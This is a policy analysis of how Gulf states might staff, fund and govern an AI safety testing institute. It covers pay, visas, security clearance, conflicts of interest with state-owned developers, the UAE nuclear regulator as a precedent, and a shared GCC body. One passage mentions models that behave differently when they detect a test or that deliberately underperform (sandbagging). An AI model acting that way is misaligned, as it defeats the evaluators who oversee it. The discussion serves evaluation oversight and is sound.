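| Computing and model access | $2.4m | $9.7m | $32.4m |
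| Other costs | $1.0m | $2.6m | $6.6m |
| Total per year | $7.4m | $22.9m | $65.4m |
| Total if technical pay doubles | $11.0m | $32.5m | $89.4m |

The smallest team would cost about as much as Canada's institute. Even with doubled pay, the largest team's annual cost would be about 6% of what Microsoft committed to its partnership with G42. Either government could afford any of these teams, so the number of suitable people limits the institute more than the budget does.

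A team of 15 could test the agents that ministries use, compare new K2, Falcon or ALLaM models with foreign open-weight ones, and test safeguards in Arabic, but it could not cover biology. It might include five evaluation engineers, three cyber specialists, two safeguard testers and two people responsible for Arabic.

The number of models a Gulf institute could test depends on how much it uses other people's methods. Suppose three people need six weeks to evaluate a model using ready-made tests, and technical staff spend 60% of a 44-week year on testing. Twelve people could then complete about 17 evaluations a year. The British institute tested a little over 30 models in about two years, with a technical staff that has since passed 100. At that rate per person, 12 people would test about two models a year. The comparison is crude, because the British staff also invent tests and do research,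 but it shows why a small team should use existing methods wherever it can.

With 40 people, the institute could add four or five biology specialists and a partner laboratory. It could also build practice versions of local industrial control systems and keep a separate team that only tests safeguards by attacking them. It would have enough people to repeat doubtful tests and have someone else check the grading.

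A team of 100 could attempt most of the British programme, including research on models that evade human control. But it would need 80 technical staff, twice the number HUMAIN says built ALLaM, and without early access to American models it might not have enough new work for them all. The staffing objection is convincing against an institute of this size but much weaker against a team of 15, which could grow if it found good people and enough useful work.

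### Pay and visas

Higher pay is the simplest reply to the objection, and it would help. A British tester on £145,000 keeps about £89,000 after income tax and national insurance. Neither the UAE nor Saudi Arabia taxes salaries, so a Gulf institute could match that take-home pay with a salary of roughly $120,000. The salaries in the costed example would be well above that figure.

But the easiest people to attract would be those already working for the Gulf's own developers. If the institute offered to double their salaries and the developers responded with raises, the state could end up paying more at both for the same engineers. It would do better to spend the money on specialists from abroad and on training. Singapore AI Safety Institute describes a similar policy at its host centre, which aims to train 100 researchers in digital trust.

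Long-term visas make foreign recruitment easier. Ray and colleagues describe a UAE visa that gives eligible jobseekers up to 120 days to look for work, and a Green Visa that lets skilled foreigners sponsor themselves instead of depending on an employer. Expatriates already make up 89% of the population, so foreign specialists would not be unusual. But Ray and colleagues warn that relying on expatriates is risky if they don't stay or if global competition for them increases. The war that began in February 2026, during which Iran threatened the UAE's AI infrastructure, may also put some people off.

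Turnover is a problem even at Britain's AI Security Institute in London. Adam Beaumont was its interim director in May 2026, but by the end of November it had two new directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, who signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). The institute's *Careers* page quotes a former chief scientist and a former research director. The New York Times reports that some people call a job there a "tour of duty", which suggests many never planned to stay.

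A large institute can survive staff turnover more easily than a small one. If each employee has a one-in-four chance of leaving in any year, a team with three cyber specialists has a 58% chance of losing at least one of them. If the only expert on a particular test leaves, work on it may stop until someone else learns it. Good records, shared code and two-year contracts with staggered end dates would reduce the damage.

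### Automation and a narrow remit

Much of the software already exists. Governments, companies and academics use the free tools from Britain's AI Security Institute, which include Inspect and, for hacking tasks, InspectCyber (Beaumont, 2025, *Our 2025 year in review*). In June 2026 the institute also released parts of the research software behind its own evaluations. A Gulf team would not have to spend its first year writing the same programs. AI can write some of the rest, and the British institute already wants staff willing to use coding agents in their daily work.

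Automation reduces an institute's need for engineers more than its need for experts. Someone still has to notice when a score makes no sense. A model may behave differently when it detects a test, or it may deliberately do badly, which testers call sandbagging. According to Beaumont, British attempts to detect this are experiments, so a small team should not expect ready-made software to catch it. People would also have to check automated grading in Arabic.

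A narrow remit is the better reply, because the institute would need fewer kinds of specialist. Singapore's institute concentrates on languages and agents. It worked with South Korea to test whether agents leak data during routine tasks, and with Canada to compare how consistently automated judges grade different languages. A Gulf institute could start with almost the same programme and leave work on pathogens to the institute in London until it had the staff to do it properly.

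The institute would then be unable to check K2 Horizon for biological risks itself. It could pay a foreign laboratory for an occasional check, as long as someone on its own staff understood the result.

### Clearance, nationality and bad news

Britain's AI Security Institute says it can hire people of almost any nationality for technical posts and that it sponsors their visas. Permission to see secrets is granted separately. Two of the common security clearances usually require at least two years of recent residence in the UK, and the highest requires ten or more. In an advertisement for a cyber programme manager, the institute was stricter, saying that applicants for the middle level of clearance should normally have lived in the UK for five years.

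If a Gulf state copied the five-year rule, a specialist who moved to Abu Dhabi in early 2027 would normally have to wait until 2032 to see secret material. Many would leave before then. The institute could let foreigners test open-weight models and ordinary agents while cleared nationals handled intelligence and the most sensitive systems. But a team of 15 might have only two or three cleared nationals, who would also have to be good enough at testing to explain the results to the security services.

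Australia chose a stricter rule and hired only citizens. Good Ancestors warned that the country had few AI safety specialists and that global companies were already competing for them. The same rule would hurt hiring much more in the UAE, where only about 11% of residents are citizens. Saudi Arabia has more nationals, but the rule would still exclude many of the people most able to start the work.

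Both states also favour nationals in hiring, under policies known as Emiratisation and Saudisation. A rule that nationals must fill half the posts would mean finding eight nationals for the smallest team and 50 for the largest. This could help the institute over ten years, because nationals are more likely to stay and can get clearance more easily. In the first two years, it could force the institute to choose between leaving posts empty and hiring weak candidates. Quotas that start low and rise as graduates finish their training would avoid most of this problem.

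Foreign testers may also be afraid to report bad news. If a tester's right to live in the country depends on the employer, a manager who dislikes a finding can threaten the family's home and the children's schooling as well as the job. Few managers would need to make the threat openly, and a tester could respond by describing a serious failure as minor.

A self-sponsored visa would weaken that threat, so the institute should help its foreign staff get one before they test anything important. It could also guarantee a year's pay to anyone it dismisses after a disputed finding, and let testers record their disagreement in the final report. A dismissed tester would still not easily find another job in the Gulf, because many of the other employers of AI specialists there are the state-owned developers whose models the tester had criticised.

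## Can a government credibly test models that it owns?

The fear of dismissal that might silence one tester could also affect a whole institute. In both countries the government would be testing models from organisations that it owns, funds or controls. A critic could set out the objection in five steps:

1. The state owns the main developers.
2. The people who run those developers would also oversee the institute.
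3. A failed test would cost them money and prestige.
4. They would therefore make sure that failures were softened or hidden.
5. Outsiders would trust a pass more than they should, and would be worse off than if the institute did not exist.

Public records largely confirm the claims about ownership and overlapping offices. The claims about hidden failures and misled outsiders are predictions, and whether they come true depends on how a government sets up the institute and who relies on its results.

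### One chairman in Saudi Arabia

The Saudi state owns almost all of HUMAIN. Its sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund (PIF), holds 51%, and the oil company Aramco has bought the other 49%, according to Arab News' *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain* (2026). The state also owns nearly all of Aramco, so the deal did not bring in an owner with different interests.

Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, who is also prime minister, chairs the fund, as PIF (2026) confirmed in April. He also chaired HUMAIN when it launched in May 2025, according to Saudi Gazette's *Crown Prince launches HUMAIN, new PIF-owned AI company to drive global innovation* (2025), though he may have left that post since the Aramco deal. He chairs SDAIA, which regulates the sector, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Saudi Arabia Doubles Down on AI Ambitions*. If SDAIA hosted an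 institute, he would lead the tester, the developer's main owner and perhaps the developer itself.

The rest of SDAIA's board would probably not counterbalance him. A 2019 decree appointed five ministers, the national security adviser and the heads of general intelligence and state security as members, according to Ajel's *New Saudi center for artificial intelligence and national data management*. Such a board could keep sensitive findings secret, but it had no seat for an outside scientist.

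SDAIA also has close ties to HUMAIN's products, having developed the first ALLaM models before HUMAIN took them over. When HUMAIN released a chat app built on a later version, SDAIA's president, Abdullah Al-Ghamdi, publicly praised it and invited people around the world to use it, according to MEA Tech Watch's *SDAIA Chief Praises Launch of HUMAIN Chat, Saudi Arabia's Arabic AI App*. If his testers later found that the app gave dangerous advice, he would have to explain why he had recommended it. The National Cybersecurity Authority, which answers to the king, would be a better host in this respect, although the crown prince heads the government in which both bodies work.

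The fund has set aside more than $40 billion for AI ventures including HUMAIN, according to OECD's *HumAIn* (2026). Aramco paid $2.6 billion in cash, plus AI and digital assets, for 49% of HUMAIN, which implies that the company is worth at least $5.3 billion. A test result that cut that value by a tenth would cost its owners about $530 million, roughly 70 times the yearly budget of a 15-person institute.

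But the owners also lose if a serious fault stays hidden. Arab News reports that Aramco expects to use HUMAIN's infrastructure for AI across its industrial operations, and an attack on an oil facility could easily do more harm than bad publicity. A government that both owns and uses a model has a strong reason to find its faults but a weaker reason to disclose them. The objection therefore applies much more to what an institute publishes than to what it reports privately to ministries.

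### The same few people in Abu Dhabi

Ownership is more mixed in the UAE. The Technology Innovation Institute belongs to the Abu Dhabi government's Advanced Technology Research Council, according to the institute's website. A 2019 Abu Dhabi law created MBZUAI. G42 has private shareholders, including Microsoft, but its chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi, according to the Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs G42 Board of Directors meeting*. He is also the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, so the government has great influence over G42 whatever the size of its stake.

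Sheikh Tahnoon also chairs the emirate's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council. The council has led AI regulation in Abu Dhabi since January 2024 and also leads funding, investment and research, according to Abu Dhabi Media Office's *In his capacity as Ruler of Abu Dhabi, UAE President issues resolution*. Sheikh Tahnoon's investment company, MGX, puts money into AI abroad. The table shows how much the leadership of the four bodies overlaps.

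| | AI council | G42 | MGX | MBZUAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheikh Tahnoon | Chairman | Chairman | Chairman | Appointed the trustees |
| Khaldoon Al Mubarak | Secretary general | Board member | Vice-chairman | Chairman of trustees |
| Jassem Al Zaabi | Member | Board member | Board member | Trustee |
| Peng Xiao | Member | Chief executive | Board member | Trustee |
| Martin Edelman | None | General counsel | Board member | Trustee |

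The MBZUAI posts are those listed in MBZUAI's *Tahnoon bin Zayed issues resolution to reconstitute Board of Trustees* (2025), and some may have changed since. The president renewed the council's membership in October 2025, according to The National's *President Sheikh Mohamed reconstitutes Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council* (2025). Xiao, Al Mubarak and Al Zaabi all attended the council's meeting a year later, as did Faisal Al Bannai, who has run the Technology Innovation Institute's parent body as secretary general. Every large developer in Abu Dhabi therefore has someone on the council that regulates it.

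Al Zaabi also chairs Abu Dhabi's Department of Finance, according to Middle East AI News' *MBZUAI board change signals new phase in university's development*. If Abu Dhabi funded an institute in the ordinary way, its director would ask for money each year from a department whose head sits on the boards of G42 and MBZUAI, which could make the director cautious even if Al Zaabi never threatened anyone.

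These overlaps are understandable, since few people in Abu Dhabi have run large technology projects and a small leadership can decide quickly. Middle East AI News saw the changes at MBZUAI as a way to bring the university closer to the emirate's investment strategy. Such close ties probably help MBZUAI get chips and money, but they are a problem for an institute that may have to tell the same people that a model should not go on sale.

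A federal institute would have more distance from G42. The new Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority reports to the federal Cabinet, and its chairman, Omar Sultan Al Olama, holds none of the posts in the table. But Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed is both president of the UAE and ruler of Abu Dhabi. A federal agency could resist a G42 executive more easily than an Abu Dhabi agency could, but neither could resist the president.

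An institute could try to avoid the conflict by testing only foreign models, but MGX has invested in the companies that make the best ones. It co-led OpenAI's $122 billion funding round, its fifth follow-on investment in the company, according to Sharjah 24's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX's second board meeting of 2026* (2026). Al Bayan reported in October that MGX had also taken part in a $65 billion round for Anthropic and had shares in SpaceX. By then OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing for possible stock market listings. An alarming Emirati report on either company's newest model could reduce the value of an Emirati investment just before MGX could sell.

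The institute's choice of which models to report on publicly could be biased even if every report was accurate. Suppose it published long reports on weaknesses in Chinese models but reported weaknesses in American ones only to their developers. It could defend each decision, since anyone can download the Chinese models and early warnings help the American companies fix theirs. But readers of the published reports would get the wrong idea of which models were dangerous.

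### The tester that built a model

The UAE's testing lab already has a conflict of this kind. In September 2026 the Cyber Security Council, which governs the lab, launched a cybersecurity model that it had developed with Open Innovation AI, the supplier of much of the lab's software. The model looks for weaknesses in code, suggests repairs and helps investigate attacks, according to Al Bayan. The partners trained it on Open Innovation AI's platform, partly with private data about cyber threats, and designed it to assist human experts.

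A model like this needs a dangerous-capability evaluation, because a model that finds flaws for defenders to repair may also help attackers exploit them. How much it helps attackers depends on how well it writes working attacks and who can get a copy. The launch announcement mentions neither an outside test nor any limit on who may use the model, although customers can run it in closed, private systems.

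If the Council sends the model to its own lab, the two organisations that built it will also supply the test software and decide whether to award the national certification mark. When Open Innovation AI announced the lab in May, it described the assessments as "sovereign, independent". They may be independent when an ordinary company applies for the mark, but an assessment of the Council's own model could not be.

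The arrangement seems to have grown out of the original partnership, not a plan to avoid scrutiny. When Open Innovation AI announced the partnership in April 2025, the company's tasks already included building AI platforms for national security and setting up testing labs. In May 2026 the two partners and the telecoms group e& launched a platform for running AI in critical infrastructure and classified government systems, according to e& (2026). Al Zaabi chaired e& at the time of the 2025 changes at MBZUAI.

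G42 has since joined the lab's work through its subsidiary Core42, which is providing the technical environment and support as ministries start to use MDASH, a Microsoft tool that finds software flaws, and the lab adds it to its tests (Al Bayan, *مجلس الأمن السيبراني و"Core42" و"مايكروسوفت" تعزز أمن البرمجيات*, 2026). The tool should help ministries repair their software sooner, but the arrangement also makes the lab rely to some extent on a company whose sister businesses may apply for the lab's mark.

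The Council's leadership is less close to G42 than these contracts might suggest. The Cabinet appointed the Council's chairman, Mohamed Al Kuwaiti, who also manages the National Data Centre under the Supreme Council for National Security, according to the World Economic Forum's *Mohamed Al Kuwaiti*. Sheikh Tahnoon reports to the chairman of that security council, according to the decree in the UAE Cabinet's *President names Tahnoun bin Zayed as National Security Advisor*. The two men therefore work in the same security structure, but this does not establish that either takes orders from the other.

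The Council could deal with the conflict quite easily by having a foreign institute or a university without a stake in the model test it, and publishing the result. Until it does, the conflict is a good reason not to house an AI safety institute inside the Council, even in a separate unit. Any such unit would need written permission to refuse work on the Council's products and to send them elsewhere.

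### How a weak test could produce a false pass

An institute under pressure could make a state-owned model look safer without falsifying any results. Its testers could give the model one attempt at each task instead of ten, which can lower the score sharply. They could test the version that refuses dangerous requests but not the one that doesn't. They could also spend two weeks on a state-owned model and six on a foreign one, or classify the worst result on the grounds that attackers might learn from it. Each choice has an innocent explanation, and a small, understaffed institute might make the same choices without any pressure.

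Outsiders struggle to tell a dishonest pass from a careless one. To do so, they need details that a certification mark does not include: how many attempts the model had, what tools it could use, whether the testers removed its safeguards, and how a comparable model did under the same conditions.

The harm from misreported test results depends on what the people who rely on them would otherwise have believed. Suppose, with invented figures, that one new model in five has some dangerous ability, and that an honest institute detects it four times out of five and never raises a false alarm. A model that passes then has about a 5% chance of being dangerous. If the institute reports half of the failing models as passing, the chance is 13%. If it reports all of them as passing, the chance is 20%, the same as before the test.

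A foreign official who knows that the institute hides failures can ignore its passing results and lose very little. The harm comes when an official believes the 5% figure, connects the model to a hospital network and cancels a separate test. A compromised institute is therefore worse than none only if people trust it and would have taken more care without it. Foreign governments would probably be suspicious from the start, but a small company in Sharjah or Jeddah might trust the institute, and it would have few other sources of advice.

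A published failure is much easier to believe than a published success, because the owners had a reason to suppress it. MBZUAI has already published some failures, including K2 Horizon's poor results against planted instructions. This counts against the prediction that organisations under the Abu Dhabi government will always hide bad results.

This evidence is only moderately strong, however. University researchers build their careers on publishing, and a government tester would have different incentives. MBZUAI also chose its own tests and published its findings only after the model's release. An institute would face a harder decision if it found the same faults before a launch that the country's leaders had already announced.

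### The UAE's nuclear regulator

The UAE already has a federal agency that regulates a state-owned company in a dangerous industry. The Federal Authority for Nuclear Regulation (FANR) licenses and inspects the Barakah nuclear power plant in Abu Dhabi, a project of the Emirates Nuclear Energy Corporation (ENEC). If a state could not honestly oversee a company it owns, FANR could not do its job.

Federal Law by Decree No. 6 of 2009 set up the UAE's nuclear regulator as a separate legal body with financial and administrative independence. It can grant, suspend and revoke licences. The Cabinet appoints its Emirati board, so the government still decides who leads it. But the first two directors general were foreigners with long careers elsewhere. William Travers had been the most senior staff official at the American nuclear regulator, and Christer Viktorsson, who took over in 2015, had worked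 for the International Atomic Energy Agency. People like them can resign and find other work, and their colleagues abroad would want to know why they had left.

The nuclear industry has powerful leaders too. An undated World Economic Forum profile lists Khaldoon Khalifa Al Mubarak as ENEC's chairman. He also chairs MBZUAI's trustees and sits on G42's board. The comparison is fair in this respect, since FANR had to regulate a company with leaders as influential as those of the AI developers.

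Foreign experts have also examined the regulator. The IAEA sent officials from other countries' nuclear regulators to review FANR in 2011, and sent another team in 2015 to see what had changed. The teams assessed whether FANR had the powers, staff and procedures for its work, and left it to FANR to judge the safety of each reactor. An AI safety institute could ask for a similar review before it tested any models.

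The best-known test of FANR's independence was the licensing of the first reactor. ENEC applied for an operating licence in 2015 and hoped to start the reactor in 2017. FANR granted the licence in February 2020, and the reactor started that August. The government evidently did not force the regulator to meet the 2017 date, despite the cost of leaving a finished reactor idle.

Even so, the delay does not prove that FANR overruled the operator. ENEC attributed it partly to the need to train staff and complete outside assessments, so both sides may have agreed that the plant was not ready. A refused licence or a large public fine would be better evidence, but any penalty against the plant's operator is less well known than the delay.

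Nuclear regulation also has outside support that AI testing lacks. No treaty requires a government to separate its AI testers from its AI developers, but the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which the UAE has joined, requires an effective separation between the regulator and the bodies that promote or use nuclear power. Members report on their progress and question one another at regular meetings. In a 2009 agreement with the US, the UAE gave up the right to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel at home, because it needed foreign reactors, parts and fuel, and its suppliers needed reassurance.

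Outside inspectors from the IAEA have a legal right to enter nuclear sites and visit them regularly, though they check whether material has been diverted to weapons, not whether the sites are safe. No outsider has a comparable right to enter a G42 or HUMAIN data centre and test a model.

Nuclear regulators also have definite standards to apply. Barakah uses a South Korean design that another regulator had already examined, and engineers can compare a pipe or a pump with agreed limits. AI testers have not agreed how many attempts a model should get at a hacking task, or at what score a developer must stop. An institute that approved a dangerous model could therefore say, perhaps sincerely, that it had used a different method, while a nuclear regulator that allowed a dangerous reactor to start would be breaking rules that every other regulator knows.

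Neighbours would also notice a nuclear accident. Qatar complained to the IAEA about Barakah in 2019, before the plant had started. But if criminals in another country used a Gulf model to prepare an attack, the victims might never learn which model it was, let alone who had tested it.

FANR, the UAE's nuclear regulator, shows that a Gulf government can build a competent regulator for a company it owns, at least if it needs foreign trust badly enough. The closest equivalent for AI is the need for American chips. The United States could in theory make chip exports conditional on credible model testing, but its July 2026 rule for the UAE did not, so the Gulf states have much less reason to accept the same scrutiny.

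### Ministers and testers in democracies

Democratic institutes are not fully independent either. The British institute belongs to a government that wants AI companies to invest in the country, and the institute could lose early access to a company's next model if it published a harsh report. The American center has already stopped publishing its research.

State ownership would add to these pressures in the Gulf. A British minister may like OpenAI for the jobs it promises but does not chair its board. Testers in London can report that one company's model is worse than another's without embarrassing the prime minister, whereas any finding about ALLaM in Riyadh would concern a project close to the crown prince.

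A larger difference is what happens after someone suppresses a result. In the American case, members of Congress and former officials spoke up. That has not restored publication, but outsiders know that something is wrong. Saudi Arabia and the UAE have no elected parliament with the power to demand an explanation, and local newspapers rarely criticise their rulers. A similar change at a Gulf institute could go unnoticed for years.

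This is a reason to ask for more safeguards in the Gulf than in Britain, and to prefer those that work without a parliament or a free press.

### Safeguards and pressure from the top

A tester has functional independence if it can choose its tests, publish its results and report failures without approval from those who own or promote the product. A state body can have this independence, as a government auditor does. But a ruler can usually cancel these safeguards in the same way he created them.

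A separate reporting line would remove the most common kind of pressure, because an executive at HUMAIN or G42 would have no authority over the institute's director. The institute should not report to SDAIA, the Cyber Security Council or Abu Dhabi's AI council, all of which promote or build AI. The national auditor might be a better parent, since its job is already to find fault with other parts of the state. A separate reporting line would not protect the institute from an order by the crown prince or the president, who could also appoint a more obedient director.

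Funding is easier to protect. A government could pay five years' budget in advance, about $37 million for the smallest team, and appoint the director for the same fixed term, so that nobody could punish an unfavorable report by cutting the next year's funds. A ruler could still dismiss the director or take the money back, but he would have to do it openly, which is more awkward than quietly declining to renew a grant.

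Officials could get around a legal duty to publish. Any sensible law would let the institute withhold details that could help an attacker, and an official who wanted to hide a failure could claim it was one of those details. The duty would work better if the institute announced in January which models it planned to test and when each report was due, because readers would then notice if the report on Falcon, for example, never appeared.

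The institute could protect its original findings in a similar way. On the day a test ends, it could publish a digital fingerprint of the full results. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the contents, but it no longer matches if anyone changes a single figure, so a reviewer who later received the full results could check that they were the originals. No ruler could withdraw the fingerprint, because copies would be all over the world. But it would not expose a test that was too easy.

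To test government-owned models credibly, the institute needs outside reviewers who can read the complete record of what a model did. Their nationality is a poor guide to their independence. MBZUAI's trustees include Lisa Su, the head of the American chipmaker AMD, and G42's board includes Microsoft's Brad Smith. Both come from outside the Gulf, but AMD sells chips for AI and Microsoft is a shareholder in G42. Better reviewers would live abroad, earn nothing from Gulf developers, and have a contract that lets them publish their own view without permission. They could then explain what they had seen even if the government stopped inviting them.

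Testing by a second institute would be the hardest safeguard to defeat. Suppose a Gulf institute evaluates 17 models in a year and softens two of the results. If a foreign institute retests four of the models at random, it has a 43% chance of picking at least one of those two. If it retests eight, the chance is 74%. If the Gulf institute softened two results every year, retesting four models a year for three years would give an 81% chance of picking at least one. The chance of detecting the problem would be lower, because honest testers can also get different scores. To make their scores comparable, both institutes would have to use the same tasks, number of attempts and tools.

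Outside testing is much easier when a model's weights are open. Neither Abu Dhabi nor Riyadh could prevent a laboratory in London or Seoul from downloading K2 Horizon, testing it and publishing whatever it found. For a closed or unreleased model, an outside institute would need access, which the government could refuse. If the government had publicly promised access beforehand, outsiders could at least treat a refusal as a warning. Testers who answered to several Gulf governments might offer some of the same protection.

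The reporting line, the budget and the duty to publish would therefore help the institute resist executives and officials, but probably not a direct order from the ruler. Published fingerprints and repeat tests of open-weight models would still work after such an order, because they depend on people and copies outside the country. Foreign reviewers would offer partial protection, since a ruler can end their access but can't stop them from speaking.

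An institute could start with the safeguards that are hardest to undo. Its first report on a state-owned model could cover K2 Horizon, and it could publish its full method and invite a foreign institute to repeat the tests. The report should give scores and comparisons instead of a pass mark, and state on the first page who owns the developer and who appointed the director. Readers could then decide how far to trust it.

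## A shared institute for the Gulf Cooperation Council

A ruler would find it harder to silence an institute that also answered to neighbouring governments. The natural host is the Gulf Cooperation Council (GCC), the regional bloc of Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the UAE, which already runs joint bodies in fields such as electricity.

### What the six states would gain

The Gulf is short of specialists, and one shared institute could make better use of them. Based on the cost estimates for national institutes, six national teams of 15 would need 72 technical staff and cost about $44 million a year. A single team of 40 would need 32 and cost about $23 million a year, and it could afford to hire biologists.

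The six states could divide the cost in proportion to their shares in the GCC Interconnection Authority (GCCIA), which runs the shared electricity grid. Based on the shareholdings listed in GCCIA's *Who we are*, Saudi Arabia would pay $7.2 million a year, the UAE $3.5 million and Oman $1.3 million. Each state would pay less than the $7.4 million that its own 15-person institute would cost. But four of the six might never found one. Two small teams, in Abu Dhabi and Riyadh, would together cost $15 million, which is less than the shared institute would cost, but they would offer less expertise.

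A shared institute would also avoid some duplicate work. A Chinese open-weight model is the same in every member state, so one evaluation could serve six governments. All six states desalinate seawater, so their testers could share one practice version of a desalination plant's control system.

Arabic tests are the easiest thing to share, though sharing them would save little labour. Abed and colleagues tried 801 prompts on seven models, which produced 5,607 answers. Rating these at two minutes each would take one person 187 hours, or about five weeks of work. The larger benefit is covering more dialects, since Kuwaitis could grade answers in Kuwaiti Arabic and Omanis could grade those in Omani Arabic. The institute would have to keep some of the prompts secret, because a developer that has seen a test can train its model to pass it.

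The most attractive argument for a shared institute is that it would be more independent of any one state that owns an AI developer. The grid authority's board has two members from each state. On a similar board, only two of the twelve directors would come from the state that owns HUMAIN, and two from the state that owns MBZUAI. This would be clearly better than an institute whose overseer also chairs the developer.

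Directors could still trade favours. The Emiratis, for example, could accept a lenient report on ALLaM in return for a lenient one on K2. The smaller states would not always vote freely either. *Wither the GCC?*, a 2026 analysis from the NUS Middle East Institute in Singapore, suggests that Saudi Arabia may use the size of its market to demand loyalty from Bahrain, Kuwait and Qatar. Shared ownership would therefore protect the institute only if directors could disagree in public.

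### Regional proposals so far

Nobody seems to have proposed a Gulf-wide body to test AI models. Several people have proposed regional AI bodies or plans of other kinds.

In May 2025 Najat Benchiba-Savenius, who runs an advisory firm for wealthy families' investment offices, called for a regional regulator with legally binding rules on AI ethics. According to Shehadi's *Call for regional AI governing body to tackle boom in Middle East*, she wanted it to cover the Arab world, including North Africa. One of her complaints was that Arabic models concentrate on classical Arabic and miss the differences between dialects. She proposed a regulator rather than a testing institute, though a testing institute could measure that weakness.

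The most detailed plan, from the Middle East Institute, is about computing power. In *From Crude to Compute*, Soliman (2025) advises the Gulf states to build data centres nationally first and connect them later. He argues that waiting for all six states to agree would cause paralysis, while never connecting the centres would waste money on duplicates. The plan includes common technical standards, compatible regulations and shared training of specialists. An American venture capital firm's policy institute supported the work, which may help explain its emphasis on construction and investment.

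In June 2026 Ahmed Al Mansouri, a member of the UAE's advisory parliament (the Federal National Council), proposed a Euro-Mediterranean and Gulf AI centre at a forum in Marrakech. The centre would coordinate research, investment and regulation and help countries develop rules for safe use, according to Nukta's *UAE calls for Euro-Mediterranean and Gulf AI center to boost cooperation*. Its proposed tasks did not include testing. A month earlier, Bahraini members of parliament had asked their government to seek a single GCC strategy for AI, as The Daily Tribune reported in *GCC AI Strategy Proposal Heads to Parliament*.

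The proposal with the most political weight came from Abdullah Alswaha, the Saudi communications minister, who in October 2026 urged GCC states to create a shared digital network and pool their computing resources, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia urges GCC to integrate digital networks, computing power* (2026). Pooled computers could run evaluations, but someone would still have to design the evaluations and hire the testers.

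### Three designs

A shared institute could be a full GCC agency, a smaller body for the states that want one, or a network of national teams that use the same tests.

| | Full GCC agency | Willing-states body | Network of national teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions | Ministers of all six states set policy, and a joint board runs the agency | The founders appoint a director and agree a yearly programme | Teams agree on common tests and decide everything else themselves |
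| Money | Fixed national shares | The founders split the cost | Each state pays for its own team |
| Access to Gulf models | All six governments order their developers to cooperate | The founders' developers sign contracts | Each team tests its own country's unreleased models at home |

All three would have much the same access to foreign models. They differ most over unreleased Gulf models and the systems inside ministries.

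A full agency would need the consent of every ruler, because the GCC's charter requires unanimity on substantive matters. Once approved, it could be governed like the GCC's electricity grid authority, GCCIA. GCCIA's chairmanship rotates among the states every three years in alphabetical order, and a committee of ministers approves expansions and tariffs, according to its *Corporate Governance*. Shareholders decide on appointments and accounts by a majority of the shares represented.

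Weighting votes by capital share would cause trouble in a testing institute. Saudi Arabia holds 31.6% of the grid authority's capital and Kuwait 26.7%, so together they can outvote everyone else. The UAE, with 15.4%, would be unlikely to submit the Gulf's most capable models to an institute on those terms. Equal votes would be fairer to the UAE, but would give Oman as much say over K2 as the UAE, which built it.

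An institute founded only by the states willing to join could start sooner than one that required all six GCC members. The UAE and Saudi Arabia are the obvious founders because they build most of the Gulf's models, and they could split the cost of a 40-person team at about $11.5 million each. However, if every report needed both governments' approval, each could block unfavorable findings about its own developers. To prevent this, the founders would have to let the director publish without a vote.

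The UAE could instead begin with Bahrain, which also signed the September 2026 call for mandatory testing, and Qatar, which signed the San Francisco Declaration. These partners would probably agree more easily, but they would add few models to test, and HUMAIN would stay outside the institute.

A network requires the least of its members. No team would have to hand a model to a foreigner, and no government would have to let another host the headquarters. It also provides the least independent testing, because each government would still be testing the models it owns.

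### The grid and the currency

Two of the GCC's most ambitious projects were a planned currency union and a shared electricity grid. The UAE left the currency union in May 2009, and the grid began to operate that July.

The six states set up the grid authority as a joint stock company in 2001, according to the Baker Institute's *Ensure GCC’s Energy Future by Reconsidering Joint Nuclear Plant Collaboration*. The first phase linked only Kuwait, Saudi Arabia, Bahrain and Qatar. Within two months, this link had helped prevent power cuts, and MEED, a business magazine, described it as a possible blueprint for other joint projects. The UAE and Oman connected later.

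The grid has supported national networks in more than 2,000 emergencies over 15 years, or two to three a week, Fast Company Middle East reported. The members provide about 85% of the authority's revenue under a fixed formula and rarely pay late. A testing institute would benefit from such a reliable income but may not get it.

The Gulf states help each other prevent blackouts, but they have been much slower to trade electricity in normal times, when they rely on their own power stations. Cross-border sales remain small and almost entirely non-cash, according to Chambers' *Power Generation, Transmission and Distribution 2026* (2026).

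The currency union needed a host country for its central bank. The UAE was the first to ask to host it, in 2004, according to the Dubai news site Emirates 24/7. On 5 May 2009 the GCC chose Riyadh, and the UAE withdrew from the union the same month. Its central bank governor called the choice of location political, according to *UAE says central bank decision ‘political’*, an Agence France-Presse report in Hürriyet Daily News. Oman had left three years earlier. An unnamed senior Gulf source said Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Qatar and Bahrain were still committed, according to Financial Mirror's *UAE withdraws from Gulf monetary union plan*. The four have never issued a common currency.

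Those four states were also the first that the grid connected, so the choice of members does not explain why the grid worked and the currency union stalled. Nor does a Saudi headquarters, since the grid authority is based in Dammam and the UAE still joined. The tasks were different, because a grid member keeps its own power stations and can see the benefit the first time a neighbour prevents a blackout, while a member of a currency union permanently gives up control of its interest rates to an institution in another country's capital.

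Two newer projects suggest that the GCC can still agree on joint institutions. In December 2025 it announced plans for a single civil aviation regulator based in the UAE, according to AFM.aero's *Gulf States Plan Single Aviation Regulator to Harmonise Airspace and Safety Standards* (2025). In November 2026 the six defence ministers approved a joint military command in Kuwait, according to The National's *GCC defence ministers approve new military command centre in Kuwait* (2026). Kuwait would be a sensible home for a testing institute too, because neither Riyadh nor Abu Dhabi would lose the headquarters to the other. However, the military command was easier to agree on because Iran's attacks on Gulf states earlier that year had made the common danger obvious, and no AI model has yet alarmed all six governments as much.

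### Rivals with models to hide

Relations between Saudi Arabia and the UAE, the Gulf's two main AI states, are now much worse than when the UAE left the currency union. In December 2025 Saudi Arabia struck the Yemeni port of Mukalla in a dispute over the UAE's allies there, and on 28 April 2026 the UAE announced it was leaving OPEC, the Saudi-led group of oil producers. In *UAE’s Saudi schism deepens with move to quit OPEC*, Martin (2026) saw hints that the UAE would also leave other multilateral bodies. The NUS Middle East Institute expects a long "cold peace" in which Gulf states increasingly deal with outside partners individually.

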